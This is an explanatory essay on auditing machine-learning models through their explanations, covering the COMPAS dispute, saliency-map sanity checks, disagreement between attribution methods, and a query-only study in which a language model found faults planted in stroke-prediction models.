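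Some conflicts with the reference come from errors in the explanation rather than in the model, and these false leads can be more common than the fidelity figure suggests. Imagine 1,000 explanations, of which 100 misreport the black box. Suppose 18 of the 900 accurate ones reveal a bad reason, and half of the inaccurate ones contradict the reference. The auditor then has 68 conflicts, 50 of them from inaccurate explanations. Only a tenth of the explanations were inaccurate, but they produced nearly three-quarters of the conflicts, because an inaccurate explanation is much more likely to contradict the reference than an accurate explanation of a mostly sound model. Finding the 18 real problems is well worthwhile if each conflict takes ten minutes to check, or about 11 hours in total, but it may not be if each check needs a panel of doctors.

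The reply doesn't answer Rudin's objection if the auditor cannot run the test, for instance because the owner has released only a file of past outputs. It also doesn't answer the objection if a bad explanation hides a fault, because the explanation then doesn't conflict with the known correct reasoning and nobody has a reason to test anything.

### The COMPAS dispute

In the dispute over COMPAS, nobody outside Northpointe, the company that made the score, could test a suspected error against the model. Northpointe derived the score from 137 questions. It gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education levels and whether a defendant had a job, but not the specific calculations.

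*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica instead used past scores, obtained from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one as medium or high risk. The regression used race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get one of the higher ratings. For the regression's baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the probability of a higher rating is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black.

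Rudin objected that a surrogate can use race and still match a model that doesn't. In an invented example, a black box flags every defendant under 25 and uses no other information. Racial group X has 50 defendants, 45 of them under 25, and racial group Y has 50 defendants, 5 of them under 25. A surrogate with the rule "flag everyone in group X" agrees with the black box on 90 of the 100 defendants. Only the other ten, whose ages are unusual for their group, reveal that the surrogate uses race instead of age.

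Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for signs of this in the Broward County data. Northpointe's documentation described the score as linear in age, so the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. They estimated that an extra year lowered the general score by 0.056 for people under about 33 and by only 0.021 for people over 50. They subtracted this age effect and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For boosted decision trees, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons (four kinds of model for each of two scores), but by about 3% at most. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly, after allowing for age and criminal history.

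Their data lacked all 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. COMPAS could give black defendants higher scores through these items without using race directly. The researchers acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

They also criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect. But ProPublica's published regression sorts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which allows for a nonlinear effect. A weaker form of the criticism still holds, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger, so the race term could include part of the effect of age.

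ProPublica's other main finding compares COMPAS's own scores with whether defendants reoffended, so it needs no surrogate, and doubts about the regression do not affect it. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Rudin and colleagues respond that these error rates take no account of age or criminal history, and that a model based only on age is just as unfair by this measure. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims using a different definition of fairness. A more faithful surrogate would not settle this part of the dispute, because the disagreement is about the reference, that is, what a fair score should look like.

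The regression's race term is a reasonable basis for further investigation, but it does not establish how COMPAS calculates its scores. Rudin and colleagues have not shown that race and its close correlates play no part, either. Someone with access to the software could make progress in an afternoon by changing a defendant's answers about work or education and recording the new score.

### Explanations that ignore the model

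For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the pixels that most affected the output are brightest. A saliency map can look convincing without describing the network. If a network outputs "dog" and the map shows the outline of a dog, this suggests that the network used the right pixels. But a simple edge detector, which marks where brightness changes sharply, also draws the outline of a dog, and it doesn't use a network at all.

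Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that separates the two. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights with random numbers. The researchers did this for the whole network at once, for one layer after another until none of the training was left, and for single layers with the rest intact.
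3. Make a new map for the same picture with the same method.
4. Compare the two maps, for example by ranking the pixels in each and calculating how well the rankings correlate.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if its map still shows a neat outline of the dog, the outline comes from the picture and the explanation method. Such a map would look the same whether the trained network relied on the dog or on the snow behind it, so it cannot expose a fault in the weights. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods failing this randomization test are inadequate for debugging.

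A good method's explanations should depend on the model's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates this with a model that has two inputs, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, which here is $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. For deep networks the outcome is less predictable. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that turned out not to depend on the weights, although both did well on other measures of quality. Both methods alter the gradients during backpropagation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the explanations from all the methods that don't alter the gradients changed when the weights were randomized.

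A companion test shuffles the training labels instead of replacing the weights. The researcher trains a second network on the same pictures with the shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If the maps look alike, they do not reflect the link between the pictures and their correct labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene.

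Passing the weight test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the test only rules out explanations that don't depend on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong. Reversing the sign of every score in an accurate attribution would make it badly wrong, but the reversed scores would change just as much as the originals when the weights change. The misreading of LIME's results, which made helpful inputs look harmful, would also have passed.

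It also requires access to the weights. An auditor who can only query the model can run a similar test by applying the explanation method to a stand-in model with meaningless outputs. If the explanations look as sensible as those for the real model, they are no use for finding the real model's errors.

Rudin's criticism of saliency maps suggests another quick check. She shows two maps for one photograph, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who print only the map for the correct class hide this similarity, so an auditor should always ask for the map of a wrong class as well.

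### When explanation methods contradict each other

Two explanations of the same output often differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction. Twenty-one had often run into contradictions. They minded when the methods picked out different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether an input raised or lowered the output. Differences in the size of the scores didn't bother them, since the methods use different scales.

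The researchers then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, change the inputs and record the outputs, and the other four use gradients. For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS ratings from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

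Two methods can contradict each other and both be correct, because they may measure different things. For patient A, changing one input at a time gave every input a score of 0, because either the record number or the pair of symptoms is enough on its own for the model to output "flu". KernelSHAP instead estimates Shapley values, which are calculated by starting from a patient with none of the three features, adding the features one by one in every possible order, and averaging each feature's effect on the output. The record number turns the output to "flu" in four of the six orders, and fever and cough do so in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 0.67 for the record number and 0.17 for each symptom. Both sets of scores are correct, but only the second would show an auditor that the record number affects the output.

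So an auditor has to know what a method measures before choosing it, but most practitioners in a 2022 study chose on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations from the six methods and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of such cases and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's general standing, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

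Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially bad for debugging. Someone who rejects the explanation that looks odd and keeps the one that looks sensible may discard a conflict with known correct reasoning before testing whether it reveals a model error. One participant instead remarked that Gradient × Input's giving weight only to age and race could be a sign of bias in the data.

Of the 14 people in the paper who had met contradictions in their own work, seven resolved them with arbitrary rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups. The sample is small and predates many current tools, so the figure suggests only that people commonly lacked a principled way to resolve contradictions.

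Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, since similar methods can share a weakness. A supplier who controls the explanations can also make a faulty model look sound.

### Scoring explanations by their predictions

Fidelity is easy to measure for a surrogate, because its outputs can be compared with the black box's, but a list of attributions produces no outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, from September 2026, turns the attributions into predictions. For each input, it draws a curve showing how much each value raises or lowers the output, according to the explanation. To predict the output for a new patient, it reads one value from each curve and adds them up. The score is the R-squared between these predictions and the black box's outputs on unseen data. The method adjusts only the overall level of the predictions, so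 a good score cannot come from extra learning.

The study tested four methods on 13 real data sets with four kinds of black box. Besides SHAP and LIME, it included partial dependence plots (PDP), which show the average output when every patient gets the same value of one input, and accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up the effects of many small changes. As a control, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of each input's effects but attaches them to the wrong values of that input:

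| Method | R-squared | With curves rescaled to fit | With values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The shuffled explanations did worse than predicting the average, as they should. LIME came last, but much of its deficit disappeared when the researchers rescaled each curve. Its fitting procedure pulls all effects towards zero, so it is a poor choice for checking how large an effect is, but it may still be useful for checking which inputs matter. SHAP did best here, but PDP did very slightly better on artificial data whose inputs were independent of each other.

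The study also describes the mistake of checking only the sum of SHAP's attributions for a case. They always add up to the difference between the black box's output and its average output, so SHAP always passes this check. Made-up scores with the same total would pass too. Patient A's scores add up to 1, but so would scores of 0.5 for fever, 0.5 for cough and 0 for the record number.

The researchers then tested the quality measures themselves. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling values, and counted how often each measure rated the intact version better. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, about as often as the best established measure, faithfulness correlation, at 98%. "Complexity" and "sparseness", which give better ratings to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, favored the intact version only about a third of the time. Noise tends to inflate a few effects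 at random, which makes the damaged explanation look more concentrated. A measure called infidelity worked well on heavy noise but rated the shuffled version better in about 65% of cases. An auditor who receives a quality score with an explanation should therefore ask which measure produced the score.

The new measure is an average, so a high score can hide a subgroup for which the explanation describes the model poorly, just as agreement on labels can. The measure also adds up separate effects, so an explanation cannot score higher for showing that inputs work together, as fever and cough do in the flu model.

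### Replacing the black box

Rudin would avoid all these checks by using a model that people can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is perfectly faithful, and any conflict with the reference can only come from the model or the reference. Her example is a set of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data to replace COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, they are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors.

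Rudin denies that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the variables have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it led the team to errors in the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) goes further, claiming that an accurate and readable model is available "pretty much always", even in place of a deep neural network. Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

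*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, by contrast, argues that a black box with explanations is more accurate than a readable model and conveys nearly as much. It compares models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, a readable model that adds up one curve per input reached 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations reached 0.895.

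That comparison understates the black box's disadvantage for debugging. SHAP's R-squared of 0.798 leaves a fifth of the variation in the black box's scores unexplained, and a fault could be in that fifth, whereas the readable model leaves none of its own scores unexplained. Losing 0.017 of AUC for this seems worthwhile when the decision is about bail or intensive care, though the figures are averages and the difference in AUC could be much larger on a particular data set. An auditor with the training data can check this with little effort by fitting a readable model and seeing how close it comes before working on an explanation of the black box.

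## Confirming a conflict by testing the model

A conflict between an explanation and the reference reasoning suggests a fault in the model but doesn't confirm one, even if the explanation's overall fidelity is high. To check, the auditor changes the suspect input and observes the black box's own outputs. If the outputs show the same conflict and the reference reasoning is sound, the fault is confirmed. This test requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, not access to the model's code or weights.

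### Five steps from conflict to confirmed fault

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Restate the conflict as a prediction about the model's outputs | A claim too vague to fail, or one that stretches the explanation to cases it doesn't cover |
| 2. Change only the suspect input | An explanation that misreports the model |
| 3. Make a control change | An effect of the test itself |
| 4. Measure the size of the effect and the share of cases affected | A real conflict that is too small to matter |
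| 5. Check on labelled data whether it causes errors | Reference reasoning that is mistaken or too narrow |

The claim "The flu model relies too much on record numbers" is too vague to fail a test, unlike the prediction "Patient B's output will change to 'no flu' if the record number no longer starts with 9." *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims about a model's internal parts. It argues that a debugging claim is falsifiable only if the intervention has predictable effects and there are clear criteria for success or failure.

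For patient B, the prediction is correct, so the attribution described the model correctly. For patient A, who has a fever and a cough, the output stays at "flu" whatever the record number. An auditor who tested only A would wrongly conclude that the record number has no effect, so it's important to test the change in many cases. Switching the record number changes the output for all of the clinic's eight patients except A and D.

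The altered input also has to describe a case that could exist. In the stroke data, a patient is either alert, drowsy or unconscious. If an auditor marks a patient as both unconscious and drowsy, the input describes an impossible case, and the model's output proves little.

The control change guards against side effects of the test. Suppose an auditor pastes grass over the snow in a photograph of a husky, and the output changes from "wolf" to "husky". The snow may have caused the first output, but the pasted patch also has hard edges, which could affect the classifier. Pasting a patch of the same size over the sky, with the snow left in place, shows how much such edits alone affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the random-weights check, familiar from saliency maps, as a control for other findings about a network's internals. When applied to probing,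 a method that trains a small classifier to read information out of a network, the control eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

For the last step, the most useful labelled cases are those where the suspect input points to the wrong answer. Among the clinic's four patients without flu, the model is wrong about C, whose number starts with 9, and right about F, G and H, whose numbers don't. Comparing overall accuracy would miss this, because if the clinic gave every patient a number that doesn't start with 9, the model would get C right but B wrong, and would still be right about six of the eight. The record number is correlated with flu in these data, so patients from another clinic would make a better test.

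### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested how well an auditor can find faults using only queries. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew what the auditor should find.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on data from patients in the International Stroke Trial: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), neural networks, and explainable boosting machines (which add up a curve for each input and the joint effects of some pairs of inputs). For each kind, they trained one model to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. These eight clean models were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. The researchers then made three faulty copies of each, for a total of 32 models to audit.

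The models express risk as log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 21.5%, the share of later patients who died, to 43%. Subtracting 1 lowers it to 9%. With $f(x)$ for the clean model's log-odds for patient $x$, the faulty copy outputs

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

The fault $\delta$ took one of three forms:

| Fault | $\delta(x)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
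| Under-predicted subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, otherwise 0 | Women who have lost half of their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | $-2\,(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$ | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off, otherwise 0 | Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 mmHg |

In the formula for a reversal, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". The fault is 0 for $x_{\text{ref}}$ itself, so the factor's effect in the faulty copy is

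$$f'(x) - f'(x_{\text{ref}}) = f(x) - 2\,(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})) - f(x_{\text{ref}}) = -(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$$

which is the original effect with its sign changed.

The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, audited each model in three separate sessions. Its only tool was a calculator that ran the auditor's code and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients the auditor made up. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a surrogate model, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. They described the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention that anyone had planted faults. They then used a program to judge the reports by rules they had fixed beforehand. They also logged every call to the calculator and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model in the query-only sessions.

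### Working through a reversed risk factor

One planted fault reverses the effect of drowsiness in the logistic regression for death or dependency. If an auditor's surrogate for this model subtracts risk for drowsy patients, that is a reason conflict, because drowsiness is an established sign of a worse outcome after a stroke.

The auditor restates "drowsiness lowers risk" as a prediction: if an alert patient becomes drowsy and nothing else changes, the model's log-odds will fall. To test it, the auditor submits $n$ alert patients twice, once as they are and once marked as drowsy, and averages the differences:

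$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f'(x_i,\ \text{drowsy}=1) - f'(x_i,\ \text{drowsy}=0)\right]$$

Planting the fault lowered the log-odds for drowsy patients by 2.18, twice the original effect, so the query returns +1.09 for the clean model and −1.09 for the faulty copy. For a patient whose risk is 61.5% when alert, the clean model predicts 83% when drowsy and the faulty copy predicts 35%.

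As a control, the auditor changes the same patients' records from alert to unconscious, which should raise the risk. If the log-odds fell here too, the auditor might have misread the output, for example by mistaking the log-odds of recovery for the log-odds of death or dependency.

The effect is too large to ignore, and it's the same for every patient because this logistic regression has no interaction between drowsiness and other inputs. The fault changes the predictions for the 22% of training patients who were drowsy. Finally, the auditor compares the average predicted risk of drowsy patients with the share who died or became dependent. The predictions should be much too low. The clean model learned its +1.09 from the recorded outcomes of real patients, so the trial's data support the reference reasoning.

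Astra reported this reversal in all three of its sessions.

### What the auditor found and missed

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 sessions, or 96%. The three sessions for each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 faults found, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the planted fault came first in the list of problems.

It missed one reversal in all three sessions, that of visuospatial disorder (difficulty perceiving where things are) in the logistic regression for death. This was the smallest reversal. The disorder raised the clean model's log-odds by 0.29 on average, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. The error could still matter to a patient. If someone's risk of death is 21.5% without the disorder, the clean model gives about 27% with it and the faulty copy gives 17%.

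Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for faults, and it found all 24, including this one. It searched for subgroups whose log-odds departed from what their other inputs implied, for established risk factors with a negative average effect, and for sudden steps. The comparison favours the script, because its programmers knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of the established risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply that knowledge and design its own search. But an auditor who already has a written list of checks can probably run them without a language model.

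The study is a single preprint on one language model and one data set. Apart from some of the reversals, every fault shifted the log-odds by a full unit, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem. The study therefore does not show how often such an auditor would find subtler faults, or kinds of fault that the prompt did not name. The trial data are also public and much studied, so some of the results may have been in Astra's training data.

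### False leads in the same audit

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. A reported subgroup or step passed if it shifted the average log-odds in the reported direction by at least 0.25, roughly the difference between risks of 21.5% and 26%. A reported reversal passed if the factor's average effect was negative. Reports that matched the planted fault passed automatically.

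Of the checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang then sorted the failures by rules they chose after seeing the results:

| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversal | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

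In most failures, the audited model did have a step where Astra reported one, and the step was at least half as large as reported but smaller than 0.25. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines produce many such small steps because their predictions are step functions. Astra listed about 20 problems per session for these models and 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

The 164 reports not found make up 15% of the checkable ones, but the share varied widely by type of problem. Of the reported steps, 9% were missing from the model, compared with 33% of the subgroups and 55% of the reversals. At least 21 of the 22 reversals that passed had been planted, so almost no other claim of a reversed factor held on average. Some of the missing problems may exist only for the particular imaginary patient Astra used to look for them. An auditor should therefore test a claimed reversal on many patients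 before showing it to a doctor.

The order of the list is useful only when there is a serious fault to put at the top. On the clean models, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 sessions. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those 21 sessions and was not in the model in 11.

Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge. Since a model can learn noise, finding a relationship in its outputs doesn't show that it exists in patients. Liu and Yang adjusted for all the other inputs and tested each of the 601 on patients who joined the trial later, and 68 (11%) held. Testing them first on the training data would have left 103 candidates, of which 34 (33%) held in the later patients. Candidates from an ordinary regression analysis held at about the same rate (30%) after the same filter. Astra's estimates of how likely each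 relationship was to hold only weakly predicted which ones did.

### When the labels contain the fault

Checking a model against labelled data won't reveal an error that the labels share. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated this with invented patients with bleeding around the brain. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to mimic deaths that go unrecorded when patients go home to die. A network trained on these labels gave these women log-odds of death 1.60 lower than a network trained on correct labels did. Its predictions would look accurate when checked against other records that omit such deaths.

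With access only to the network's predictions, Astra still found the problem. It fitted a simple additive model to the predictions and looked for groups that departed from it. It identified the women farmers in all three runs and raised no false alarms in three runs on the network with correct labels. Access to the weights did not improve its results. A script found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70.

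Such a search finds an unexplained departure but doesn't show whether it is an error. Women farmers might really have had a lower risk. To decide, someone has to ask whether there is a medical reason for the difference and how the hospital records deaths.

Retraining the model to see whether a pattern returns is also an unreliable test, because training can repeat the same error. In the same study, three networks trained on resamples of one set of simulated patients all showed an interaction between two laboratory values that was absent from the formula used to generate the data.

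### Testing shortcuts in text classifiers

An auditor can change one value in a table of patients and leave the rest alone. This is harder with text, because removing a word can change the meaning and therefore the right answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a test for classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These classifiers can do well by using shortcuts. In the training data, for instance, a second sentence with a word such as "never" more often contradicts the first.

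The test has four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a condition that a program can check. It proposed 625, and statistical filters reduced them to ten that were associated with a label.
2. A program takes sentence pairs that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. It checks whether the classifier outputs the suggested label more often for these than for pairs without the pattern.
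3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the right answer. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the right answer without seeing the original label.
4. The classifier processes both versions. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

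Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. All ten patterns passed the second stage for both. The rewriting test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs of each. Four of the ten were:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Average drop in BERT, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
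| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The last pattern had the strongest association with its label in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from its failure that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is reasonable, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. The measured drop of 7.4 points is larger than some of the confirmed drops, and the test used only 27 examples, so it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The third pattern in the table is better evidence, because the same rewritten sentences clearly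 affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa also partly makes up for a missing control. The test compares each rewritten text with the original, not with a rewrite that keeps the pattern, so some of the drop might come from GPT-4o's style. But style alone could explain the drop only if it affected BERT and not RoBERTa.

The test depends on the quality of the rewrites. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the right answer and 98 had lost the pattern. But the program that checks for a pattern can define it too narrowly. In one published example, the rewrite replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because "cannot" is not on its list of words, although a classifier could still respond to it. Rewrites often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drop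 is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

Testing a model on labelled data shows how many errors a confirmed shortcut causes. HANS, a separate test set, includes sentence pairs that share most of their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT classified 9.5% of these pairs correctly, and RoBERTa 80.5%. Word overlap was a confirmed shortcut in both models, but it caused far more errors in BERT.

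A confirmed dependence may also be legitimate. In a classifier that detects toxic comments, removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, which is a serious problem for people who discuss their religion. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. The test counts both dependences as spurious, so the reference reasoning is needed to tell them apart.

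On film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 testable patterns, which were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion the classifier has to detect. The result is from a single training run of BERT.

### Repairing the model and repeating the test

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests whether deleting the suspect input is enough to repair a confirmed fault. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predicts the label from those scores, so users can see an unwanted concept and remove it.

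One of their data sets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. Six computer science students marked the concepts that had nothing to do with the birds. The researchers then compared three repairs by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | PIP-Net (concepts are image patches) | Post-hoc CBM (concepts are words) |
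|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the second model, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background so heavily that it had learned little else. Ordinary retraining has a different weakness. The training pictures still link birds to backgrounds, so after the students removed concepts such as "lake" and "forest", the retrained model started using "water" and "bamboo" instead.

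CBDebug, the researchers' own method, weakens the link in the training data. It scores every training picture for the removed concepts and trains a small classifier to tell the real combinations of scores and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. If $\eta$ is the probability this classifier gives that picture $i$'s combination is a shuffled one, the picture gets the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

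Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds are on water and 45 of 50 landbirds are on land. Shuffling the labels would put about 25 pictures in each of the four combinations. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5, or 5. With these weights, all four combinations count equally, so the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also blends unwanted backgrounds into some of the low-weight pictures.

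CBDebug produced gains, but they were uneven. For Post-hoc CBM, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. Weighting without the blended pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%. The students' average agreement about what to remove was 98% for image patches but only 51% for named concepts.

A successful repair can lower average accuracy, so an auditor who compares only averages could reject it. On a task of telling blond from dark hair, where the original model relied on gender, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

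After any repair, the auditor should repeat the test that confirmed the fault. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with rewritten sentences they had kept out of the retraining. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced examples reduced its dependence on the confirmed shortcuts by 62%, but it also reduced accuracy on the worst group of sentences from 62% to 38%. The repeated test alone would have made this repair look like a success, so the auditor also has to recheck the error rates.

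The repeated test should also include cases that the repair was meant to leave alone. Liu and Yang asked Astra to edit the weights of the network that underestimated women farmers' risk so that these women's log-odds rose by exactly 1.6 and everyone else's stayed the same. The network could not do this exactly. Under a one-sentence default instruction, Astra declined the task in all three runs. In three more runs, they told it to give the closest approximation, but gave it no calculator or stated tolerance. Each time it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which minimised the largest error for any one patient. A test on the women alone would have shown that the repair fixed half the problem, but not that it also raised everyone else's predicted risk.

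## How the model's accuracy changes what a conflict shows

An audit can find more conflicts than there is time to test on the model, so it helps to know beforehand how likely a conflict is to indicate an error. That depends partly on how often the model is wrong. A moderately accurate model is clearly better than chance but often wrong (for example, 75% correct on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer). The figures in the next two calculations are hypothetical.

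### Which of the two is wrong in an answer conflict

On a yes-or-no task, if the black box and its surrogate disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let $b$ be the black box's error rate, $s$ the surrogate's error rate and $j$ the share of cases where both err. The black box alone is wrong in $b - j$ of all cases and the surrogate alone in $s - j$, so they disagree in $b + s - 2j$. Therefore

$$P(\text{black box wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{b - j}{b + s - 2j}$$

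This exceeds one half only if $b - j > s - j$, that is, if $b > s$. So the black box is more likely than its surrogate to be the source of the conflict only if it makes more errors.

| $b$ | $s$ | $j$ | Fidelity | Black box wrong when they disagree | Black box wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 93% | 14% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 88% | 42% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 85% | 67% | 18% |

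The black box is equally accurate in the last two rows, but in the last row a disagreement points to the black box because the surrogate is more accurate than the black box.

That is unusual, because people fit a surrogate to the black box's outputs, including the wrong ones. Where the errors follow a simple pattern, the surrogate learns it. The clinic's black box is wrong about patients C and E. Its surrogate is wrong about both and also about D, so $b$ and $j$ are both 0.25, $s$ is 0.375, and the formula gives 0. The two models disagree only about D, where the surrogate is wrong, so comparing their answers finds neither of the black box's errors.

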